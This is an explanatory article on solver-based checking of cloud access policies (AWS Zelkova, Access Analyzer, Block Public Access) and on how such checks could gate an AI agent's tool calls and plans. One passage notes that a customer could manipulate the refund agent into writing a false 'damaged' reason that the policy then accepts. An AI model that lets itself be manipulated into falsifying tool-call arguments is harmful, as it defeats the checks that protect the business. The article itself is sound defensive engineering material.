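# Automated reasoning over access policies, and its use for checking AI agents' plans

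## Access policies, tool calls and the two kinds of check

Automated reasoning over access policies uses logic solvers to work out what a set of permission rules allows. These rules determine, for example, whether a stranger on the internet can open a company's files in the cloud. All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, an article on security at Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines automated reasoning as a class of algorithms that search for mathematical proofs that a complex system is correct. Cloud providers run these proofs over their customers' permission rules. Many companies also use a simpler kind of program, which accepts or rejects one proposed change to their systems before it takes effect.

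Both practices predate AI agents, which are programs in which a language model acts by calling other software. An agent that can issue refunds or delete files needs permission rules as much as an employee does. Whoever deploys one would like to know whether the checks that cloud engineers already run can also vet the agent's proposed actions.

### Access policies and policy engines

An access policy is a set of formal rules that state who may do what to which resource, and under which conditions. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) divides a rule in the AWS policy language into five parts. The effect is either allow or deny. The principal is the user, account or service seeking access, the action is the operation it is trying to perform, and the resource is what the operation would act on, such as a file. An optional condition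 tests further facts, such as the network address the attempt comes from. A request is one attempt by a particular principal to perform a particular action on a particular resource, together with the facts that conditions test.

If no rule matches a request, the request is denied. A matching allow rule overrides this default, and a matching deny rule overrides every allow rule, wherever it appears in the policy. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* calls a refusal an implicit deny when no rule applies and an explicit deny when a deny rule applies. The distinction matters when debugging a policy, because adding an allow rule fixes an implicit deny but not an explicit one.

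In an invented example, a shop runs an AI agent, `support-bot`, that handles complaints and can give refunds in whole dollars. The managers want it to give small refunds without extra conditions, larger ones only for damaged goods, and none above 500 dollars.

| Rule | Effect | Principal | Action | Resource | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | allow | `support-bot` | refund | any order | amount is at most 200 |
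| A2 | allow | `support-bot` | refund | any order | reason is "damaged" |
| D1 | deny | anyone | refund | any order | amount is above 500 and payment method is "card" |

A policy engine is a program that takes one request or document and a policy and returns a decision. Suppose `support-bot` wants to refund 120 dollars to a customer's card because a parcel came late. The engine compares the request with each rule. A1 matches, since 120 is below 200. A2 does not, because the reason is lateness, and D1 does not, because the amount is too small. An allow rule matches and no deny rule does, so the engine allows the refund. If the amount were 300, no rule would match, and the result would be an implicit deny. If the amount were 700 and the reason were "damaged", both A2 and D1 would match, and the engine would deny the refund because a deny rule overrides an allow rule.

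Engineers often write such rules as policy-as-code, versioned and testable program text that a policy engine evaluates. They can then review a change to a refund limit like any other software change. Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine, makes decisions but does not enforce them. Other software sends it structured data and must act on the decision it returns, or the policy has no effect.

### Agents, tool calls and plans

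*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model with tools it can call and an environment, such as a database, that the tools read or change. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Other software runs the function and returns the result, so the model never accesses the database directly. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, gives the example of a call to the tool `search` with one argument, the query "otters". A call from `support-bot` would name the tool `refund` and include an order number, an amount, a reason and a payment method.

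A tool call therefore translates almost directly into a request. The agent is the principal, the tool's name is the action, and the arguments supply the resource and the facts that the conditions test. A gate, a component outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call before it runs, can pass this request to a policy engine and enforce the decision. The Model Context Protocol attaches an input schema to every tool, which describes the parameters the tool expects, for instance that a refund amount must be a number. The access policy instead determines whether the agent may refund that amount to a particular customer. The protocol separately requires servers to implement access controls.

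One weakness of the translation is that `support-bot` writes the reason for a refund itself, whereas a caller cannot easily fake the network address it calls from. If a customer persuades the model to write "damaged", the call satisfies A2 even if that reason is false, and the policy engine has still evaluated the policy correctly.

A plan is the set of tool calls an agent intends to make, with their order, branches and the data passed between them. For a complaint about a broken lamp, `support-bot` might plan to look up the order, refund the full price if the order record confirms the damage, and otherwise write an apology. Before the look-up returns, nobody knows which branch the agent will take or how much the lamp cost, so the refund call has a variable in place of the amount. An airline plan from He and colleagues has the same shape: look up a reservation, compute the hours since booking,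 cancel if 24 or fewer have passed, and refuse otherwise. Sometimes the missing value does not exist yet. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's tool specification, one call creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier, which every later call must include as an argument.

### One request, or every request

The engine's decision on the 120-dollar refund covers only that refund. The managers are worried about whether the policy allows *any* refund above 500 dollars, and it does. For example, the engine would allow a 501-dollar refund for damaged goods that goes to a gift card. A1 does not match because the amount is too high, but A2 matches because it has no limit on the amount. D1 was supposed to catch this case, but it does not match because it tests for payment by card.

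A concrete request that breaks the property, like this one, is a counterexample. This one arose because D1 was written when the shop took only cards, and nobody updated it when the shop added gift cards.

AWS offers both kinds of check. Its policy simulator lets customers test individual requests, and its analysis tool Zelkova reasons about all possible requests at once. The same policy text can be used for both, and Cedar, a newer AWS policy language, has tools for each.

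Testing might not have found the gift-card hole, even with many tests. Suppose that in the shop's records one refund in 50 is above 500 dollars, one in 20 is for damage and one in 100 goes to a gift card, and that these properties are independent. Then only one request in 100,000 would expose the hole, and a test suite of 10,000 requests drawn from those records would miss it about 90 percent of the time. Handwritten tests could miss it too, since the person who forgot about gift cards in the rule is likely to forget about them in the tests.

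A careful tester could do better by reading the rules. The amount can fall into three ranges (up to 200, from 201 to 500, above 500), the reason is "damaged" or it isn't, and the method is "card" or it isn't, which makes twelve combinations for refunds by `support-bot`. Testing all twelve would have exposed the hole. This method works well for a policy of this size, but each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations, and thirty independent ones give more than a billion. Patterns make testing harder still, because a rule may cover every file whose name begins in a certain way, and then it isn't obvious which names to try. Backes and colleagues report that some AWS customers tried to list all possible requests and soon found it intractable.

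### Satisfiable, valid and sound

An SMT solver does the tester's case analysis mechanically. It is a program that decides whether a logical formula over strings, numbers and similar data can be made true. (The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories", the theories being those of arithmetic, strings and so on.) To use one, somebody has to turn the policy into a formula that is true exactly when the policy allows a request. For refund requests by `support-bot`, where the principal and the action are fixed, the policy comes out as

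*P* = (amount ≤ 200 ∨ reason = "damaged") ∧ ¬(amount > 500 ∧ method = "card")

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The allow rules stand in the left bracket, joined by "or" because either suffices. The deny rule stands in the right bracket with a "not" in front.

A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes it true, and valid if every assignment does. *P* is satisfiable because the 120-dollar refund makes it true, but it is not valid because a 300-dollar refund for a late parcel makes it false. A policy with a valid formula allows everything, and one with an unsatisfiable formula allows nothing.

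The managers' property is that whenever the policy allows a refund, the amount is at most 500. The formula for this is *P* ⇒ (amount ≤ 500), where the arrow means "implies", and the managers want it to be valid. Solvers search for satisfying assignments, so one gives them the negation, *P* ∧ (amount > 500). **A property holds for all requests exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable**, because a request makes the negation true exactly when it makes the property false. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, part of the documentation for the solver Z3, gives this as the standard way to prove anything with a solver. If the negation is satisfiable, the satisfying assignment is a counterexample to the property.

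How does the solver find it? A common technique, which the survey article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* explains, splits the work between two procedures. One treats each elementary statement as a bare true-or-false switch and looks for a setting of the switches that makes the whole formula true. The other checks whether that setting makes sense as arithmetic or as text. On the refund policy the exchange might go as follows:

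1. The switch procedure sets "amount ≤ 200" and "amount > 500" both to true, which satisfies the formula on paper.
2. The arithmetic procedure rejects this, since no number is both, and adds a new clause that forbids the combination.
3. The switch procedure tries again. "Amount > 500" has to be true, so "amount ≤ 200" must now be false. That forces "reason = damaged" to be true and "method = card" to be false.
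4. The second procedure finds values that fit, such as 501, "damaged" and "gift card".

Any payment method other than "card" would work in the last step, including an empty string. The solver doesn't restrict payment methods to those the shop offers unless somebody adds that as an assumption. In an example from AWS, a solver asked to prove that *x* + *y* is greater than *x* − *y* returns a counterexample such as *x* = 5, *y* = −1, but it can prove the claim if *y* is assumed to be positive. Similarly, the managers' property is valid if every refund is assumed to go to a card, and D1 was a correct rule for as long as that assumption was true. Deleting the payment method from D1 fixes the rule. The negated property then requires the amount to be both above 500 and not above 500, so the solver reports that it is unsatisfiable, and the limit holds for every request that the formula describes.

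This result is useful only if the analysis is sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it does not, given its model of the system. A script that searches the policy text for a deny rule containing "amount is above 500" is unsound, because it would find the original D1 and wrongly report that the limit was in place. Some AWS customers wrote similar checks for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard in the wrong place. Backes and colleagues call these checks helpful but unsound, because they do not fully account for the policy's meaning. They make the same criticism of earlier academic work that translated policies into logic but searched for violations only up to a fixed bound.

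Soundness holds only "given its model", and the model may omit something that matters. Suppose the refund tool also accepts a currency. A refund of 450 pounds passes the repaired policy but costs the shop more than 500 dollars. The proof was correct about the number called "amount", but not about the sum of money the managers had in mind. Soundness doesn't rule out false alarms either. A counterexample with an empty payment method may describe a request that no real customer can cause, so somebody has to decide whether it matters.

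### Policies, calls and plans

Checks like these can apply to a policy, a single tool call or a whole plan. A solver can check the policy before any agent runs. A policy engine can evaluate a single tool call, because the call reaches the gate with all its values filled in. The engine cannot evaluate a whole plan before the first call, because the price of the lamp is still missing.

A solver can treat the missing price as a variable and search for a value at which the policy would refuse the planned refund. With the repaired policy it immediately finds one, 501 dollars, at which `support-bot` would get halfway through its plan and then be denied. If the plan has a further branch that passes anything above 500 dollars to a human, no such value remains, and the policy won't refuse the refund call whatever price the look-up returns. This assumes that the agent copies the price and the reason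 faithfully from the order record. So far the method is the same as for checking policies, except that the unknown values are in a plan instead of a request.

But a plan has several calls, and each may change the environment in which the next one runs. Backes and colleagues point out that the AWS model assumes the environment stays fixed during a single access request, an assumption that fits one request much better than an agent making a series of calls. For example, the airline plan in He and colleagues' paper omits a check, required before any cancellation, that the passenger has not already flown. This rule concerns the order of calls, and a formula about one request cannot take an earlier call into account unless somebody supplies the history as input. The shared logic therefore does not by itself settle how much of the cloud practice carries over from checking a policy to checking a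 plan.

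## How Zelkova reasons about every request a cloud policy allows

Several research groups used logic to compare permission rules before Amazon did. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, a tool that takes two versions of a policy and lists every kind of request on which they disagree. It reads a subset of XACML, a standard XML-based language for access policies, and turns each policy into a decision diagram, a graph that tests a series of yes-or-no facts to reach a decision. In the paper's example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy and by mistake gives them the same rights as the faculty. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that only the new version permits. Four of them involve final grades, which the assistants should not touch. An administrator can spot the mistake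 in this list without first writing down a property that the policy must satisfy.

Margrave could not handle a condition such as "younger than 18". In *Automated Verification of Access Control Policies Using a SAT Solver*, Hughes and Bultan (2008) covered more of XACML by translating policies for a SAT solver, which resembles an SMT solver but handles only true-or-false variables. They combined a voting policy (adults only, one vote each) with a rule that lets people see the results. The combined policy let a 17-year-old who had already voted cast another vote by asking to vote and to see the results in a single request. Their tool searches only up to a bound that the user picks. If that bound had limited strings to fewer than six characters, the tool would have missed this flaw because it could not have produced the action name `getresult`.

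Network rules avoid the problem because the values they test have a fixed length. An ordinary internet address is a 32-bit number, and a solver can cover all such numbers without a bound. *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2014) describes SecGuru, a Microsoft tool that uses this approach to check firewall and router rules, including some lists of a few thousand rules. For one type of filter, SecGuru already used the formula that Amazon would use, in which a packet passes if some allow rule applies and no deny rule does. Microsoft has run SecGuru in its Azure cloud since 2013, according to *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019).

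File names in a cloud can have almost any length, and policies describe them with wildcards. Amazon's tool, Zelkova, therefore needed an encoding that could handle text of unbounded length.

### A policy as one formula

Zelkova rests on a single operation, which decides whether one policy is at most as permissive as another. To perform it, Backes and colleagues turn each policy into a formula over variables that describe a request: *p* for the principal, *a* for the action, *r* for the resource, and one variable for each further fact that a condition tests. AWS calls such a fact a condition key. If *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the allow rules and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on the deny rules, the policy becomes

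(*A*₁ ∨ *A*₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(*D*₁ ∨ *D*₂ ∨ …)

The refund policy of `support-bot` had this shape too.

Each rule is itself a formula. It may list several principals, actions or resources, and a request needs to match only one entry in each list, so the entries are joined by "or". The request must match all three lists and meet every condition, so these parts are joined by "and". A condition is met if the request contains the condition's key and the key's value passes the test for at least one of the values the rule lists.

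The paper's running example concerns a course with an exam and an answer sheet, kept in Amazon's file storage service S3. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants (`tas`) read both files. Policy Y lets everybody read everything under `cs240/`, except that students may not read the answers. To keep the formulas short, let *read* stand for "the action is `getObject`", which is Amazon's name for reading a file. Let *exam* stand for "the resource is `cs240/Exam.pdf`" and *answers* for "the resource is `cs240/Answer.pdf`". Then:

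```
X0 = read ∧ exam ∧ (p = students)
X1 = read ∧ (exam ∨ answers) ∧ (p = tas)
Y0 = read ∧ (r begins with cs240/)
Y1 = read ∧ answers ∧ (p = students)

X = X0 ∨ X1
Y = Y0 ∧ ¬Y1
```

*Y*₀ doesn't mention *p*, because the rule applies to every principal.

X is at most as permissive as Y exactly when *X* ⇒ *Y* is valid. To prove that it is, we check the two cases in which X allows a request. If *X*₀ is true, a student is reading the exam. The file is under `cs240/`, so *Y*₀ is true, and it isn't the answer sheet, so *Y*₁ is false. Y therefore allows the request. If *X*₁ is true, a teaching assistant is reading one of the two files. *Y*₀ is true again, and *Y*₁ is false because the principal isn't `students`, so Y allows this request too. A solver gets the same result by showing that *X* ∧ ¬*Y* is unsatisfiable.

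The reverse implication fails. Suppose `visitor`, a principal with no connection to the university, tries to read `cs240/Answer.pdf`. *Y*₀ is true and *Y*₁ is false, so Y allows `visitor` to read the exam answers, while X denies the request because neither of its rules covers `visitor`. Y also allows students to read other files, such as any class roster. Whoever wrote Y's deny rule was presumably thinking of students and forgot about everyone else.

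Each comparison thus involves two implications, and Zelkova's answer depends on which of them are valid:

| *X* ⇒ *Y* | *Y* ⇒ *X* | Answer about X, compared with Y |
|---|---|---|
| valid | not valid | less permissive |
| not valid | valid | more permissive |
| valid | valid | equivalent |
| not valid | not valid | incomparable |

Comparing exam policy X with Y gives "less permissive". If someone adds a rule to X that lets teaching assistants upload files, the answer changes to "incomparable", because X then allows an upload that Y denies, while Y still allows the visitor's read that X denies. People who review policy changes may well see this answer often, since an edit that removes one permission and adds another produces it.

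Zelkova can also return "unknown", either because a policy contains something it can't handle or because the solvers ran out of time. A program that calls Zelkova has to treat "unknown" as a failure to prove the property. A deployment script that blocks a policy only when the check comes back negative will let through policies that Zelkova couldn't analyze. The 2018 version also didn't show users counterexamples. It reported that Y was more permissive than X without producing the visitor's request, and Backes and colleagues listed counterexamples as future work.

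### Writing the requirement as a second policy

To check whether a policy meets a security requirement, one can write the requirement as a second policy and compare the two. Hughes and Bultan had already used this approach, which spares users from learning a separate language for properties.

Suppose the university wants people to read files only from its own private network, which has the identifier `vpc-111bbb222`. The administrator writes a policy B with two allow rules. One allows `getObject` if the request comes from that network. The other allows every action except `getObject`, from anywhere. B serves only as an upper bound on what an acceptable policy may allow. Nobody would put it into force, because it lets strangers delete files.

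B allows every action other than `getObject` because the requirement concerns only reading. Without this rule, a policy that let a lecturer upload a file would exceed the bound and cause a false alarm. B refuses only `getObject` requests from outside the network, so any request that the tested policy allows and B refuses violates the requirement. If there is no such request, the tested policy implies B and the requirement holds.

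Policy Y fails this test because it lets `visitor` read the exam from home. Adding the network condition to Y's allow rule fixes this. However, the check covers only the restrictions in B. If the storage service has another action that returns a file's contents, B allows that action from anywhere, and a policy that passes the check may allow it too.

The same operation can confirm that a policy allows enough access. The administrator writes a lower bound, such as a policy *L* that allows teaching assistants to read the answer sheet and nothing else, and asks whether *L* ⇒ *Y* is valid. It is, so *Y* also lets the assistants read the sheet. Amazon GuardDuty, a threat-detection service, uses Zelkova to check that a new user's policy contains the permissions the service needs.

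Zelkova also checks for public access by comparing policies. According to AWS, it compares a customer's policy with a special one and reports public access if the customer's policy is more permissive. *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2019) mentions that S3 Block Public Access is also based on this check.

### Conditions on facts that are missing

Ordinary conditions fail if the request lacks the key they test. A read request with no network identifier doesn't satisfy B's network condition, so B doesn't allow it, as the administrator would want. But AWS also has operators that pass when the key is missing, and they are easy to confuse with the ordinary ones.

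Backes and colleagues show this with Amazon SQS, a service that passes messages between programs through queues. Two policies each allow anyone to send a message to any queue, on the condition that the message comes from a source called `mytopic`. They differ only in the name of the operator, `ArnEquals` in one policy and `ForAllValues:ArnEquals` in the other. The formulas for the condition are:

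- with `ArnEquals`: source exists ∧ source = mytopic
- with `ForAllValues:ArnEquals`: source exists ⇒ source = mytopic

If the request contains a source, both formulas give the same result. If it contains none, the "and" makes the upper formula false, but the lower one is true because an implication with a false left side is always true. Under the lower formula's policy, anyone on the internet can send messages to the queue by leaving the source out. Zelkova's built-in check correctly classifies the `ArnEquals` policy as not open to the world and the other as open.

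A script that searches the policy text for a condition on the source would pass both policies, and a tester who fills in a source for every test request would find no difference between them. The solver finds the difference because the formula has a separate true-or-false variable for "source exists", and the solver tries both values. Rules for a tool with optional arguments need a similar variable for each one. In the shop, an allow rule of the form "if the call names a payment method, it must be a card" would let `support-bot` make any refund as long as it names no payment method.

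### Names, patterns and addresses

Policies mostly test text. In AWS, the wildcard `*` matches any number of characters and `?` matches exactly one. Zelkova turns patterns with at most two `*` and no `?` into simple tests of whether one string begins with, contains or ends with another, which solvers handle well. For example, the pattern `cs2*/Exam*` becomes "begins with `cs2` and contains `/Exam`".

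The translation has to account for pieces of a pattern that can overlap. The string `abc` begins with `ab` and ends with `bc`, but it doesn't match `ab*bc`, which needs two b's. Zelkova adds a clause that rules out `abc`.

The simple tests don't work for patterns with more wildcards, because they don't check the order of the pieces. For example, the string `acbd` begins with `a`, contains `b` and `c`, and ends with `d`, but it doesn't match `a*b*c*d` because the `b` comes after the `c`. For such patterns, and for any pattern with a `?`, Zelkova switches to regular expressions, a more general notation for sets of strings. It also does this if a policy compares the same key both case-sensitively and case-insensitively. The case-insensitive comparison then becomes a pattern that accepts either case of each letter, such as `[uU][pP]` for "up", and the other comparison stays exact.

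Zelkova represents network addresses as 32-bit numbers, as SecGuru does. A range such as `11.22.33.0/24` covers all addresses whose first 24 bits match those of 11.22.33.0. To test whether a request's address is in this range, Zelkova sets the address's last 8 bits to zero and compares the result with 11.22.33.0. For the wider range `11.22.0.0/16`, it sets the last 16 bits to zero and compares the result with 11.22.0.0. Any address that passes the narrower test must pass the wider one, so the implication from `/24` to `/16` is valid, and a solver proves it by reasoning about bits. The reverse implication fails because an address such as 11.22.44.1 is in the wider range but not the narrower one.

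Implication alone doesn't show how many addresses a policy admits. For example, a policy can admit the whole internet through two ranges that each cover half of all addresses. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (2024) extends Zelkova to classify a policy as public if the number of addresses it admits exceeds a threshold.

### The worst case and the usual case

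Backes and colleagues report that the wildcards make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete. A program can solve it using memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the policy, and the problem is as hard as any other that can be solved within such a memory limit. Every known method for PSPACE-complete problems can take exponential time on the worst inputs.

The paper states the result without a proof, but a small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a program reads a file name from left to right and has to decide whether it matches `*a??????????`, that is, whether the eleventh character from the end is an "a". Because the name could end at any point, the program has to keep track of which of the last eleven characters were "a", which gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 different combinations. Every further question mark doubles the number. If one rule allows this pattern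 and another denies a similar one, the solver has to track both at once, and the numbers can multiply.

General-purpose solvers can also fail on much shorter patterns. Z3 and CVC4, the two solvers Zelkova used in 2018, both failed to determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No such string exists, since the first `*` in the second pattern can match the extra "b". The solvers are built for the more general problem of equations between strings, and a small change in the input could make them go from answering quickly to never finishing. Amazon therefore built Z3Automata, an extension of Z3 that turns each regular expression into a machine with finitely many states, much like the program in the example above. This method always gives an answer eventually, though the machines can become very large.

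Zelkova runs all three solvers in parallel and returns the first answer. To measure how this worked, Backes and colleagues drew at random one million checks that came out unsatisfiable and one million that came out satisfiable, and recorded which solver was fastest:

| Outcome of the check | Z3 | CVC4 | Z3Automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsatisfiable | 965,092 | 34,908 | 0 |
| satisfiable | 959,543 | 39,932 | 525 |

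Z3 won about 96 percent of the time, and Z3Automata never won on an unsatisfiable formula. In Amazon's experience, the contradiction in such formulas always lies in the simple parts. For example, if a formula requires the principal to be both `students` and `tas`, a solver can stop there and ignore the patterns. To show that a formula is satisfiable, a solver has to find values that fit every part, including the difficult patterns. Z3Automata won only 525 times, but those wins include cases on which the other two solvers would have run forever. Ten million satisfiable checks would include about 5,000 such wins, and Zelkova received between a few million and tens of millions of calls a day.

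In a separate random sample of one million policy questions, Zelkova answered 99 percent within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policy, translate it and build the reply. These numbers are from 2018, when difficult patterns were rare in AWS customers' policies, and an unusual policy could take longer. The paper doesn't report how often the answer was "unknown".

The published encoding was detailed enough for outsiders to copy. The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* describes a simplified tool based on the 2018 paper. Its makers built it because some customers couldn't use Zelkova directly to check policies before deployment.

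### What the policy language leaves out

Much of this speed comes from the AWS policy language, which lacks several things that ordinary programs have.

The policy language has no loops. Each rule contributes one piece to the formula, so the formula is complete once the translator reaches the end of the policy. If a rule could repeat a step an unknown number of times, the translator would have to either stop after a fixed number of repetitions, which would bring back the unsoundness of a bounded search, or use a harder kind of proof.

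Policies can't do arithmetic either. A condition can test whether a number is at most 200, but it can't add two numbers or compare a string's length with anything. This keeps numbers and text separate, and the text problems stay within regular expressions, for which a known method always terminates.

The formula needs only one set of variables because the environment stays fixed while AWS decides whether to allow a request. If evaluating one rule could change a fact that the next rule tests, the formula would need a new copy of that fact for every step.

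Users write the requirements in the same language, so the restrictions apply to them too. B can express "only from this network", but no policy of this kind can express "at most three refunds per customer" unless another program keeps the count and supplies it as a fact in the request. A plan in which `support-bot` goes through all of a customer's orders, adds up the refunds and updates the database after each one would breach all three restrictions.

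### When several policies decide together

Zelkova's 2018 encoding covers one policy at a time, but an AWS access decision often depends on several. A company can attach one policy to a file store, another to the employee or program requesting access, and others to the whole organization. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) show in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* that one can't simply run Zelkova on each policy and combine the results.

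In their example a role named Ace, which belongs to account 111, wants to read from a store named Photo, which belongs to account 222. (A role is an identity that people or programs can take on.) Because the request crosses from one account to another, both sides have to agree. Photo's owner may also grant access to account 111 as a whole and leave it to that account's administrator to pass the permission on. Barnett and colleagues go through three cases:

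| Case | Ace's policy | Photo's policy | Zelkova on each policy alone | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | allows account 111 | no, no | deny |
| B | allows the read | none | yes, no | deny |
| C | allows the read | allows account 111 | yes, no | allow |

In case C, Zelkova finds that Photo's policy doesn't allow Ace, because the policy names "111" and the principal in the request is "111/Ace". That answer is right for the policy taken alone. But cases B and C now give the same pair of answers and opposite decisions, so no rule for combining the two answers can be correct. An auditor who required a "yes" from both policies would get a dangerous kind of unsound result in case C, concluding that Ace cannot read Photo when it can.

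The remedy is to evaluate Photo's policy twice with different principals. Write *I* for the formula of Ace's policy and *R* for that of Photo's, each with the principal in brackets. If no policy contains a matching deny rule, AWS allows the request when

*I*(111/Ace) ∧ (*R*(111/Ace) ∨ *R*(111))

The formula is true in case C because *I*(111/Ace) and *R*(111) are both true. It is false in case B because no policy makes either *R* true, and in case A because *I* is false. Amazon's newer tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, builds such formulas for all combinations of policy types, while Zelkova still translates each individual policy. A small special-purpose language describes which policy the engine evaluates for which principal, and in what order.

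The real engine has to decide about a billion requests per second, so its code is optimized for speed. Nobody had translated that code directly into logic because the resulting formulas would be hard for both people and solvers to work with. Amazon's public documentation is easier to read but doesn't follow the code closely enough. Barnett and colleagues wrote their model so that each line corresponds to a line of the engine. To test it, they generated about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, covering every mix of policy types that allow a request, deny it explicitly or don't mention it. They then compared the decisions of the model, the engine and a third program they had written from the documentation.

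The model and the engine agreed every time. The program based on the documentation got two edge cases wrong, and AWS changed the documentation as a result. It now includes a warning about combining a permissions boundary (a cap on what an identity may do) with a deny rule that applies to everyone except a listed principal. A model that an outsider builds from the documentation alone will probably inherit any gaps of this sort.

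The agreement is good evidence for the model, but it comes from tests, not a proof about the engine's code. The tests also focus mainly on how policies combine. They assume that Zelkova handles each individual policy correctly, because it has been used and tested for years.

The larger formulas take some extra time. In a sample of one million requests, half took no more than 182 milliseconds and 99 percent no more than 349. One of Amazon's security tools, which looks for everyone who can reach sensitive customer data, had merged policies by its own method before calling Zelkova. On 3,819 of its requests, both approaches gave the same results, and the new one took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. Amazon switched the tool to the new approach anyway, because the new model had passed the comparison with the engine and its speed was largely comparable. The switch also let the tool handle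 more types of policy, such as those attached to the data itself.

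## Choosing questions that people can act on

Zelkova usually compares two policies in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to write the policy to compare against. Typically, developers write the access policies and a security engineer writes the requirements for what those policies may allow. Amazon found that writing the requirements was the bottleneck. It takes a lot of effort up front, and the check returns only a yes or no, which doesn't show whether the requirement itself was right.

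Users also needed a good deal of skill. They had to work out which criteria mattered to them, express these as Zelkova queries and interpret the results, according to Backes, Berrueco and colleagues in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*. Amazon therefore replaced the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?". The new tool, IAM Access Analyzer, answers with findings, which are short statements such as "members of organization 2 have access". A person decides whether each finding is intended. In *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, Gacek says this inverts the usual procedure, because the tool discovers the properties and customers then choose among them.

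### How Access Analyzer computes its findings

The findings must be sound, meaning that every request the policy allows falls under at least one of them. A person who approves every finding has then approved everything the policy allows. The findings must also be specific, because "everybody has access" is a sound summary of any policy. And there must be few enough of them to read, which rules out listing the allowed requests one by one, since there are 10¹² possible AWS account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible IPv6 addresses.

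Backes and colleagues explain their method with a policy that has three rules:

- Allow requests from network a or network b.
- Allow requests from members of organization 2.
- Deny requests from network b unless the requester belongs to organization 1.

The algorithm first collects the values that the policy mentions, which are two networks and two organizations. The policy treats all other networks alike, and all other organizations too, so one extra category for each is enough. This gives nine combinations, and Zelkova can determine for each whether the policy allows it:

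| | Organization 1 | Organization 2 | Any other organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network a | allow | allow | allow |
| Network b | allow | deny | deny |
| Any other network | deny | allow | deny |

Turning each "allow" into a finding would give five findings, three of which just show that network a has access. The number of combinations also grows very quickly as the policy includes more facts. The algorithm therefore starts with the broadest finding and splits it only when necessary. For each candidate finding, it checks whether the policy allows any request that the candidate covers but none of its narrower versions cover.

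1. The first candidate is "any network, any organization". Its narrower versions cover every request that involves a named network or organization, which leaves only the bottom right cell. The policy denies that cell, so the algorithm splits the candidate.
2. The four new candidates are "network a", "network b", "organization 1" and "organization 2". For "network a", the cell that remains is the top right one, which the policy allows, so "network a" becomes a finding. "Organization 2" becomes a finding because the policy allows its members in from other networks. The other two candidates fail and the algorithm splits them.
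3. The two findings already cover all the resulting candidates except "network b and organization 1". The policy allows this combination, so it becomes the third finding.

This took six queries instead of nine. The result is slightly too broad, because "organization 2" includes its members on network b, whom the policy denies. An exact finding would read "organization 2, but not from network b". Amazon gave up this precision because negations make findings harder to judge. A finding that is too broad can cause a false alarm, but it can't omit access that the policy grants.

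To test the method, Backes and colleagues drew 1,387 policies at random from those in use and kept the 165 that had at least ten possible findings. For 64 percent of these, the algorithm returned at most a fifth of the possible findings. It took less than 430 milliseconds per finding on all policies but one, which took 2.3 seconds. The approach depends on people judging the findings correctly, which Backes and colleagues did not test.

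Access Analyzer reduces the number of judgements customers must make by reporting only access from outside a "zone of trust", such as their own account. Customers can archive a finding if they intended the access. For other findings, the tool links to the policy that grants the access, and marks the finding as resolved once somebody has fixed the policy. Access Analyzer repeats the analysis whenever a policy changes, and at regular intervals in case it missed a change. This repetition helped raise Amazon's use of SMT solvers from about a thousand calls a day to a billion within five years.

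### What "public" means

Block Public Access requires even less from customers. It protects buckets, the containers in which S3 stores files, and a customer only has to switch it on. Since April 2023 it has been on by default for new buckets. Because customers don't say whom they trust, Amazon had to define "public" in a way that works for everyone.

AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* describes a check that infers from the policy whom the customer trusts, then looks for access by anyone else. A policy that admits only the members of one organization doesn't count as public, even if the organization has hundreds of thousands of users, because somebody owns and controls its membership.

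The tool classifies another policy in the same article as public, even though it looks much stricter. The policy admits only users named Alice who carry the tag "finance", belong to some organization, use two-factor authentication and a secure connection, and call from the private network address 10.20.30.40. Each condition tests something that the requester controls. Any stranger can open an AWS account, create a user called Alice with the right tag, and assign that address to a machine in their own private network.

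In most cases the tool doesn't need a solver. *Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes how the tool first removes the parts of a policy that grant access only to trusted parties. Often so little remains that the remaining text is enough to show the policy isn't public. The solver checks the other policies, such as one that allows everyone in one rule and denies everyone outside an organization in another.

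Internet addresses didn't fit this definition. A company may own all 16,777,216 addresses that begin with 19, and a policy that admits them is reasonable. But a policy that lists hundreds of blocks of this size can admit the entire internet. After talking to customers, Amazon decided that a policy is public if it admits more addresses than one such block contains. This is hard to check with an SMT solver, which looks for one satisfying assignment and doesn't count how many there are.

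*Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* avoids the counting by grouping addresses that the policy treats alike. In its example, users named Alice may connect from addresses that begin with 14 or 15, and users named Bob from those that begin with 20 or 21, but a deny rule blocks every address that begins with 14. The relevant addresses form three groups: those that begin with 14, those that begin with 15, and those that begin with 20 or 21. The size of each group is known in advance, so in a single query the solver can test one address from each group and add up the sizes of the groups that pass. The second and third groups pass and together contain 50,331,648 addresses, so the policy is public.

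### When the solver runs out of time

S3 calls Zelkova when a user attaches or changes a policy, and the user waits for the answer. The production time limit is three seconds. On 700,000 randomly chosen policies with internet addresses, one version of the counting method exceeded this limit 13 times and another version 7 times.

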